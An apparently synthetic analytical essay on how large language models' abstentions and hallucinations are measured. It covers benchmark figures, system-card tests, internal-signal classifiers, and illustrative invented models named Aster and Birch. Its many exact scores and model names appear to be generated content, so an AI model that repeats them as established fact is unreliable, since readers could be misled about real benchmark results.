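In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting had the best accuracy on the current version, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong, and its replies to the remaining 10% were partly right or abstentions. These figures imply a hallucination rate of about 69%. Its abstention recall can't be higher than about 31%, whatever it would have said on the questions it declined. The three outcomes are therefore enough to show that it rarely abstained when it should have.

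By the same figures, Fable 5.1 would score slightly lower on the index if it correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.11 for its higher hallucination rate.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together these imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, and that about 37% of its replies were partly right or abstentions. It gave few wrong answers, but it may have withheld many right ones, and the published figures don't show how many.

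Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took Carbon's top net score to mean that it was the model least likely to hallucinate. But Artificial Analysis lists a lower hallucination rate, 4%, for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. Given the 4% rate, Argon answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly and gave no full answer to about half. It may be better than Carbon at recognising what it doesn't know, or it may simply decline more often.

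#### Partial and hedged answers

The denominator of the hallucination rate includes both partly right answers and abstentions. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per ton. A model that replies "25" gets the same credit as one that declines, even though its user has learned something useful.

The grading prompt also includes a question about who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply expresses ignorance but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the prompt labels the reply as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's rule, the reply would probably be incorrect because it also names Goldman. An evaluator could grade the best guesses in replies like this without prompting the model again.

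### Developers' system cards

In 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic ran three tests of factual questions without web search and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Its main measure was correct answers minus incorrect ones, the same as Artificial Analysis's net score. On 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview was correct 60.1% of the time and uncertain 12.9% of the time, which leaves 27.0% incorrect.

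Its abstention recall on that test was therefore at most 32%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Mythos Preview probably knows more, but some of the difference could come from questions that Opus 4.6 declined and would have answered correctly.

OpenAI has often measured errors in longer replies instead. Its 2025 chart for GPT-5 gives the share of claims that were incorrect, the share of responses with at least one major error, and the number of correct claims per response. It has no category for declining. The thinking version of GPT-5 made errors in 4.5% of its claims, against 12.7% for the older o3. The number of correct claims helps show whether a model makes fewer errors by saying less. GPT-5 averaged 7.2 per response and o3 averaged 7.7, so shorter or emptier replies can't be the main reason for GPT-5's lower error rate.

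According to *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on the model's card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for hallucinations on real conversations that users had flagged. Users presumably flag false statements more often than refusals, so such a sample would contain few questions that the older model had declined.

Error rates can be hard to interpret without a count of abstentions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures after an October 2026 update. The new version may know less, or it may try to answer questions that the previous one declined. A table that also counts declined questions would help to tell these apart, because their share would fall if the new version were attempting more.

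### What publishers would need to release

To judge whether a model's abstentions were warranted, readers also need to know how many of the declined questions it gets right in a second pass that requires an answer. If the model in the example gets 10 of its 30 declined questions right, its abstentions have a precision of 67% and a recall of 50%, and it needlessly declined 10 of the 60 questions it could get right, or 17%. Artificial Analysis would have to ask Gemini 4 Carbon at most about 1,100 of the benchmark's 3,000 questions again, and it could keep the questions private.

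Wei and colleagues nearly had this number for SimpleQA in 2024. To study whether models know how reliable they are, they used another prompt that asked for a best guess and a confidence percentage. Matching those guesses to the questions each model had declined would have given an estimate of B and D, but the paper reports the two experiments separately.

Publishers should also report the number of partly right answers separately. Artificial Analysis's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate all follow from the counts of right and wrong answers, so a reader can't use them to tell how many of the other replies were abstentions and how many were partly right.

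A record of the outcome for each question would be more useful still, because others could then apply their own labels. It would be especially useful if the developer asked each question several times. If a model answered a question correctly in eight runs and declined it in two, those two abstentions were probably needless, although the model may have failed to recall the answer in those runs.

Outsiders can already do some of this work because Artificial Analysis publishes part of its question set. Across 86 models, the average net score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones. If a model declined 180 of the 600 questions in the original public set, a researcher could force answers to those questions and estimate its precision to within about seven percentage points. Developers can train on public questions, though, so the result might not hold for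 the private set.

### Users who care only about wrong answers

Someone who only wants to avoid false information doesn't need to know what a model would have said when it declined to answer. A three-outcome report counts the wrong answers the model gave, and the answers it withheld don't affect that count.

A user who wants to know how often a model gives wrong answers should look at wrong answers as a share of all questions, not at the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. A model with 80 right answers, 8 wrong and 12 declined has the same hallucination rate, 40%, as a model with 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 declined. But the first model gives wrong answers to 8% of all questions and the second to 20%.

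Users who also value right answers can still choose between models without knowing which abstentions were warranted. They can decide how many wrong answers one right answer makes up for, then calculate Chow's score from the published totals. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if that number is more than about two, and Carbon scores higher if it is less. This comparison holds only for questions like those in the test, and for users who consider every abstention equally bad.

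Even for these users, the definition of "declined" matters. A reply that the thought experiment "could have been" Goldman's may leave a reader with the wrong name, yet Artificial Analysis would count it as an abstention.

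## The same abstentions scored under different labels

No developer publishes all six counts for a deployed model, so this section illustrates the effect of the label with two invented models, Aster and Birch. Both take a test of 1,000 questions, of which 300 are unanswerable. If they had to answer the other 700, each would get 420 right and 280 wrong. They differ only in which questions they decline.

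| State of the question | Questions | Aster declines | Birch declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model would be right | 420 | 42 | 28 |
| Answerable, model would be wrong | 280 | 140 | 28 |
| Unanswerable | 300 | 210 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 392 | 326 |

F1, the usual way to combine precision and recall, is twice the number of warranted abstentions divided by the sum of the number of times the model abstained and the number of times it should have.

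| Label | Aster: precision | Aster: recall | Aster: F1 | Birch: precision | Birch: recall | Birch: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-based | 54% | 70% | 61% | 83% | 90% | 86% |
| Model-relative, answerable questions only | 77% | 50% | 61% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Combined | 89% | 60% | 72% | 91% | 51% | 66% |

Birch has the higher F1 under the question-based label, and Aster does under the other two. Birch declines almost every unanswerable question, but it declines only 10% of the questions it would get wrong, barely more than the 7% of those it would get right. Aster answers more of the unanswerable questions but declines half of the questions it would get wrong. The question-based label counts all 140 of those abstentions as mistakes.

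Both models have high precision under the combined label partly because it marks abstention as warranted on so many questions. A model that declined questions at random would average 58% precision under that label, compared with 40% under the model-relative label and 30% under the question-based one.

The recall formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues, which mixes the criteria, gives 48% for Aster and 49% for Birch. Birch's 252 wrong answers to answerable questions increase the denominator of its recall, which nearly cancels its lead on unanswerable questions.

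### What always holds when the label changes

If an evaluator switches from a question-based label to a combined label and the replies stay the same, precision rises by D / (B + D + F), the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer to an answerable question. This share is 36% for Aster and 9% for Birch. Precision can't fall, because the share can't be negative.

Combined precision is also at least as high as model-relative precision, D / (B + D), because adding F to the top and bottom of a fraction no greater than 1 can't reduce it.

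Recall can go either way, because combined recall is a weighted average:

combined recall = w × D / (C + D) + (1 − w) × F / (E + F)

Here w is the share of would-be-wrong questions among all those that call for abstention, (C + D) / (C + D + E + F). Combined recall therefore lies between model-relative and question-based recall. In the example w is 280/580, or 48%. Both models are better at declining unanswerable questions than questions they would get wrong, so their combined recall is lower than their question-based recall. A model that declined 180 of the 300 unanswerable questions and 224 of the 280 would-be-wrong ones would have question-based recall of 60% and combined recall of 70%.

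The same algebra shows that F1 rises if model-relative recall is more than half of the question-based F1. Aster's F1 rises because its recall of 50% is more than half of 61%, its question-based F1, while Birch's F1 falls because its recall of 10% is far below half of 86%.

### Two signals inside the model

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* suggests that real abstention methods can produce a pattern much like Birch's. Wagner tested how well his classifiers separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the range of scores across his five models on SelfAware (0.5 is chance).

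| Source of the signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words of the question only | not tested | 0.87 |

The hidden state also predicted correctness, mostly in the larger models. It scored about 0.6 in the two smallest and at least 0.80 in the other three.

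Average scores for the three states show the pattern more directly. These are for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, in standardised units:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability score from the hidden state | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence groups wrongly answered questions with unanswerable ones, while the answerability score groups them with correctly answered ones. Wagner had trained the answerability classifier with right and wrong answers under the same label, which could have caused this grouping, so he trained another version without any wrongly answered questions. It still grouped them with the answerable questions, separating them from unanswerable ones with scores of 0.97 to 0.98.

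#### Why a detector can be near chance under another label

Each score above is the chance that a classifier ranks a random question from one group higher than a random question from the other. If one group is a mixture, the score is the weighted average of the scores for its parts. The answerable group mixes questions the model gets right with questions it gets wrong.

Suppose that on the test Aster and Birch took, one detector perfectly separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A second detector, which uses confidence, ranks right answers above both wrong answers and unanswerable questions 80% of the time, but can't tell wrong answers from unanswerable questions.

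| Detector | Question-based label | Model-relative label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Confidence | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The confidence detector's 0.68 is 60% of 0.80 plus 40% of 0.50, because the model would answer 60% of the answerable questions correctly. At 30% accuracy, roughly that of Wagner's models, the score would be 0.59, which is within the range he measured. At 90% it would be 0.77. Confidence therefore did poorly in his experiment partly because the models were often wrong, and a more accurate model might look better at spotting unanswerable questions without being any better at telling them from its own errors.

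Under the combined label, the two detectors score almost the same, although they fail on different questions.

#### Natural false premises

On CREPE's natural questions, a simpler method scored 0.74 to 0.78, slightly above the hidden-state classifiers' best score of 0.73. It uses the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. Wagner takes this method from earlier work, including *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), and doesn't claim to have discovered that hidden states encode answerability.

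Some of the signal carries over between kinds of question. A classifier trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. In a test with one model, it scored 0.76 at separating questions about made-up countries from questions about real ones.

Asking the models directly worked less well. On SelfAware, a model's stated probability that it could answer scored 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B but only 0.59 for Qwen2.5-14B. On CREPE, no model exceeded 0.66. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones. When he gave that instruction only on the 35% of questions selected by the hidden-state classifier, it challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. He describes this as roughly tripling precision, but with equal numbers of both kinds of question, precision as usually defined rose from 56% to 75%.

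CREPE's questions call for long answers that Wagner couldn't grade automatically, so he had no right-or-wrong labels for them. The evidence for the three-state pattern comes from SelfAware, where the models answered in a few words.

### A budget for each kind of error

Wagner also tested an abstention rule that limits the two errors separately. In the letters used earlier, its limits apply to

- E / (E + F), the share of unanswerable questions that the system answers, which must be at most 15%
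- C / (C + D), the share of would-be-wrong answers that the system gives, which must be at most 50%

The limits apply to two rates. The first is the share of unanswerable questions that the system answers, which is one minus question-based recall. The second is the share of questions it would get wrong that it answers anyway, which is one minus model-relative recall. Within these limits, the system should give as many right answers as possible. Aster answers 30% of the unanswerable questions and 50% of the questions it would get wrong, so it exceeds the first limit. Birch answers 10% of the unanswerable questions and 90% of those it would get wrong, so it exceeds the second.

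The system answers only if a question's answerability and confidence scores each meet a threshold. Wagner chose the two thresholds on one part of the data and checked them on a second. He counted a rule as certified if statistical upper bounds on both error rates were within the limits, with 90% confidence overall. He used a third part to measure how many right answers each rule let through. He compared the two-threshold rule with rules that use only one of the scores and with a classifier that combines both scores into one. In the table, an asterisk marks certified rules.

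| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers available | 8 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| Confidence only | 1* | 3 | 3* | 5* | 7 |
| Answerability only | 4 | 1 | 6* | 7* | 6* |
| Merged score | 7* | 6 | 8 | 13* | 8 |
| Two thresholds | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12* | 8* |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two-threshold rule let through more than twice as many right answers as confidence alone, and one fewer than the merged score. For Qwen2.5-14B, Wagner's table shows that both the two-threshold rule and the answerability-only rule were certified, although he writes that only the two-threshold rule could be. The rules that use one score were each certified on three models, and the two that use both scores were each certified on two. The rules that use both scores usually let more right answers through, but the counts are too small to say by how much.

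The certificates also depend on how the data are split. Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits for each of four models, and it certified the two-threshold rule in 68 splits for Llama-3.1-8B and 18 for Gemma 2 2B. Certified rules rarely broke their limits on new data. But the 50% limit is loose, and no two-threshold rule met a 30% limit on any model, partly because each check had only about 20 questions that the model would have answered wrongly.

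On CREPE, Wagner limited only the share of false-premise questions that the system answered, again to 15%. He could certify this limit for four of the five models, but in the final test those systems answered 9% to 25% of the questions without false premises.

All five models date from 2024. Wagner ran them on a laptop, using compressed versions of the three largest. It is unknown how strongly the two signals separate in current models.

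### Asking a model why it declined

The usual terms for these two causes come from statistics. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines *aleatoric* uncertainty as coming from randomness that no further information can remove, such as the outcome of a coin flip, and *epistemic* uncertainty as coming from a lack of knowledge. These terms fit abstention poorly, because a missing detail is a defect of the question, yet the user can supply it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the split too crude for language models.

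*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies abstentions by what the model should do next. Under "data uncertainty", the question as asked has no unique answer, so the model should ask the user. Under "model uncertainty", the question has an answer that the model can't reach, so it should use a tool. The paper's benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions, and each model must either answer or state one of these two reasons for declining.

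Ren and colleagues score the same replies twice. The first F1 score credits a model for reporting data uncertainty on unanswerable questions, and the second for reporting model uncertainty on answerable questions it failed to answer correctly. Reporting the wrong reason lowers the score. They count shares of each group instead of numbers of questions, so that group size doesn't affect precision. The table gives five results, in percent, for mathematical problems. The second F1 score can only use questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it covers a different set for each model.

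| Model | Accuracy | F1, data uncertainty | F1, model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.2 | 74.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235B without thinking | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B with thinking | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

GPT-4o mini does better than GPT-5 mini on the first score and much worse on the second, a reversal similar to the one between Birch and Aster. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B never correctly attributed a failure to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason learn to expect that a solution exists, and attribute the failure to the question when they can't find one.

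Models sometimes mistook a flaw in the question for a limit of their own ability, and sometimes the reverse. One problem compares how much chocolate two people make per hour without giving either amount. Models would introduce symbols for the missing numbers, then attribute the failure to find the values to their own inability. When asked which joke somebody had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day, models that didn't know often called the question vague. A combined label would count declining either question as warranted, whatever the reason.

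Many of the scores look better than they are. A model that declined every question and always attributed this to the question would have 100% recall and 50% precision on data uncertainty, for an F1 of 67%. Qwen3-8B scored only slightly higher, 69.8%, on questions that require knowledge, and its 4.0% on model uncertainty shows that it almost never correctly attributed an abstention to its own limits. A model that always gave its own limits as the reason would also score 67% on model uncertainty, and only one of the 18 models beat that on the knowledge questions. The average of the two scores is harder to inflate, because a model that always gives the same reason averages 33%.

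Ren and colleagues also didn't make models answer the questions they had declined. They therefore count every abstention on an answerable question as a failure to answer it, which assumes that the model wouldn't have got it right. Artificial Analysis makes the same assumption in its hallucination rate. The assumption is at least partly wrong for the knowledge questions, because models were more accurate on them when told to always answer.

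Asking for a reason may not change how often a model declines. On GAIA, a set of questions that usually require web searches, two models declined about as often when asked for a generic "I don't know" as when asked to give one of two reasons.

Models can also learn to give the right reason for abstaining more often. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 mathematical problems, including some with a missing condition and some too hard for it. A right answer or a correct reason earned a point, and most other replies lost one. If the model failed an answerable problem but admitted its own limits, it scored zero. Its score for model uncertainty on mathematical problems rose from 23.3% to 53.5%, while its accuracy and its score for data uncertainty barely changed. Training only on answerable problems cut the score for data uncertainty from 68.6% to 21.4%.

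Ren and colleagues treat the two causes as mutually exclusive but acknowledge that they can overlap. For example, a model may lack the knowledge to see that a hard problem is missing a condition.

#### Are the two kinds of abstention separate inside the model?

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that two reasons for abstaining, that a question is ambiguous and that it asks about something that doesn't exist, are partly connected. For *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. In one set, the change makes a clear question ambiguous, for instance by no longer specifying which *Casino Royale* film it refers to. In the other, the change replaces a real entity with an invented one, so that the question might ask who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. For each set, they calculated the direction in which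 the change moves a model's internal activations.

In Qwen3-4B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That is low, but the similarity between two random directions in 2,560 dimensions is typically only about 0.02 away from zero. Pushing the model's activations away from the ambiguity direction also made it abstain less on the invented entities, so the connection affects behaviour.

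The second set, which Itai and colleagues call "model knowledge", contains questions about things that don't exist, such as who wrote an invented novel. A question-based label would count these as unanswerable too. The study therefore compares two kinds of unanswerable question, and doesn't show what happens when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, such as the name of the mayor of Viborg. It also covers only two small models.

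Questions that a model gets wrong also differ in how confident the model is. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) pushed three models towards abstaining. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors the models were unsure about, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors they made confidently. If a label counts confident errors as questions the model should abstain on, a method that depends on the model's doubt will miss them. The same study found that the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

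### One set of replies under two definitions of abstention

Changing what counts as an abstention can alter a finding as much as changing which questions call for one. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about Minecraft. The unanswerable questions are about features documented on the game's wiki only after March 2025, and the models could search only older pages.

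One question is how many armour points copper horse armour gives, and the correct answer is 4. Gemma 4 31B replied that its sources didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and so would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count only the first reply as an abstention, because the second denies that the item exists, which the model had no way to check.

By this strict rule, turning on thinking made 8 of 13 models abstain significantly less when they couldn't search. The average drop was 14 percentage points, mostly because the models began denying premises instead. Newer models were no better than older ones. Thakur and colleagues then rescored the replies with a lenient rule that also counts premise denials as abstentions. Searching still helped, but the findings about thinking and release dates changed. *AbstentionBench*, whose judge accepts corrected premises,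 is closer to the lenient rule.

The questions labeled unanswerable have answers, so, as with Feng and colleagues' election questions, a system should abstain only if its documents are old and it was not trained on newer data. Thakur and colleagues asked the models the same questions without search to check whether any already knew the answers.

The answerable questions have a related problem, because the search did not return the passage with the answer for 63 of them (9%). A model that doesn't know the answer to one of these from memory would be right to decline, but declining would lower its rate of attempted answers.

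### The case for one score

A false answer misleads a user who can't recognize it as false, and it matters little to that user whether the question had a true answer. Image-recognition researchers have had the same debate. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes that a classifier should reject the images it would get wrong, whether or not they resemble its training data.

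Decision theory supports a single score if both errors are equally costly. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable and p the chance of a right answer if it is answerable. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c, and an answer to an unanswerable question loses v. On average, answering earns

(1 − u) × (p − c(1 − p)) − u × v

If v equals c, this simplifies to q − c(1 − q), where q is (1 − u) × p, the overall chance of giving a right answer. This is Chow's rule again, and the system needs only one number. Ravikumar notes that any choice of rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions reduces to a single threshold, provided that abstaining earns less than a right answer and at least as much as a wrong one.

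If v is larger than c, the system needs u and p separately. Suppose c is 1 and v is 4. If a question certainly has an answer and the model would get it right 72% of the time, answering gains 0.44 points on average. If a question has a 20% chance of being unanswerable and the model would otherwise get it right 90% of the time, the overall chance of a right answer is still 72%, but answering loses 0.16 points on average.

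*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves a similar result for classifiers that may receive inputs of a kind they weren't built for. The best rule adds the expected error on a familiar input to a term for how likely the input is to be unfamiliar, weighted by the penalties for errors and abstentions and by how common unfamiliar inputs are. It then compares the total with one threshold. Calculating the total requires an estimate of each part.

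In a simulated example, two common metrics ranked three methods in opposite orders. One metric measured only how well a method separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and the three methods scored 0.88, 0.86 and 0.76. The other also took into account whether the classifier's answers were right, and the same methods scored 0.82, 0.83 and 0.86. A fourth method, which used both estimates, tied for the best score on each metric.

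A single score is also convenient for tuning. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies abstention in models that process images and text, sets the thresholds of the methods it compares by maximising a harmonic mean on some benchmarks. It counts an answerable question as correct if the answer is right, and an unanswerable one if the model abstains. If the mean is taken over the rates for these two kinds of question, Birch scores 69% and Aster 61%. A model gets no credit for declining an answerable question it would get wrong, so this tuning does not favour thresholds that prevent such errors.

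### The case for two scores

An overall score can improve while one kind of error gets worse. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0 to compare two ways of training a classifier that decides whether to release a model's answer. One method raised the overall answer score by 4.0 points for one model and 1.9 for another. Both gains came from releasing more right answers, but the system also released more answers to unanswerable questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm those extra answers do.

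The two errors also need different remedies. If the question lacks a detail, the model should ask for it, and more training on facts won't help. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. If the model lacks a fact, it can search for it. A developer who knew only that Aster has a combined recall of 60% wouldn't know which remedy to work on.

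A combined score also has a hidden weight that changes with the model. In the formula for combined recall, w is 48% for Aster and Birch. A model that made half as many errors on the same test would have a w of 32%, so its score would depend more on the unanswerable questions. Two models can therefore have different combined recalls even if they decline the same share of each kind of question.

If evaluators score abstentions on unanswerable questions separately from abstentions that avoided a wrong answer, they can also use separate evidence for each score. An error in labeling which answers would have been wrong then doesn't affect the score on unanswerable questions. Wilcox and colleagues similarly report false abstentions separately from answers given when no option was correct.

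Choosing between Aster and Birch requires deciding how much each kind of error matters, because the two scores alone don't rank the models. If every wrong answer, including any answer to an unanswerable question, loses as many points as a right answer gains, Aster scores 148 points and Birch 110. Birch scores higher if the penalty for answering an unanswerable question is more than about 1.6 times the penalty for other wrong answers. With equal penalties, Birch also scores higher if more than about 41% of the questions are unanswerable.
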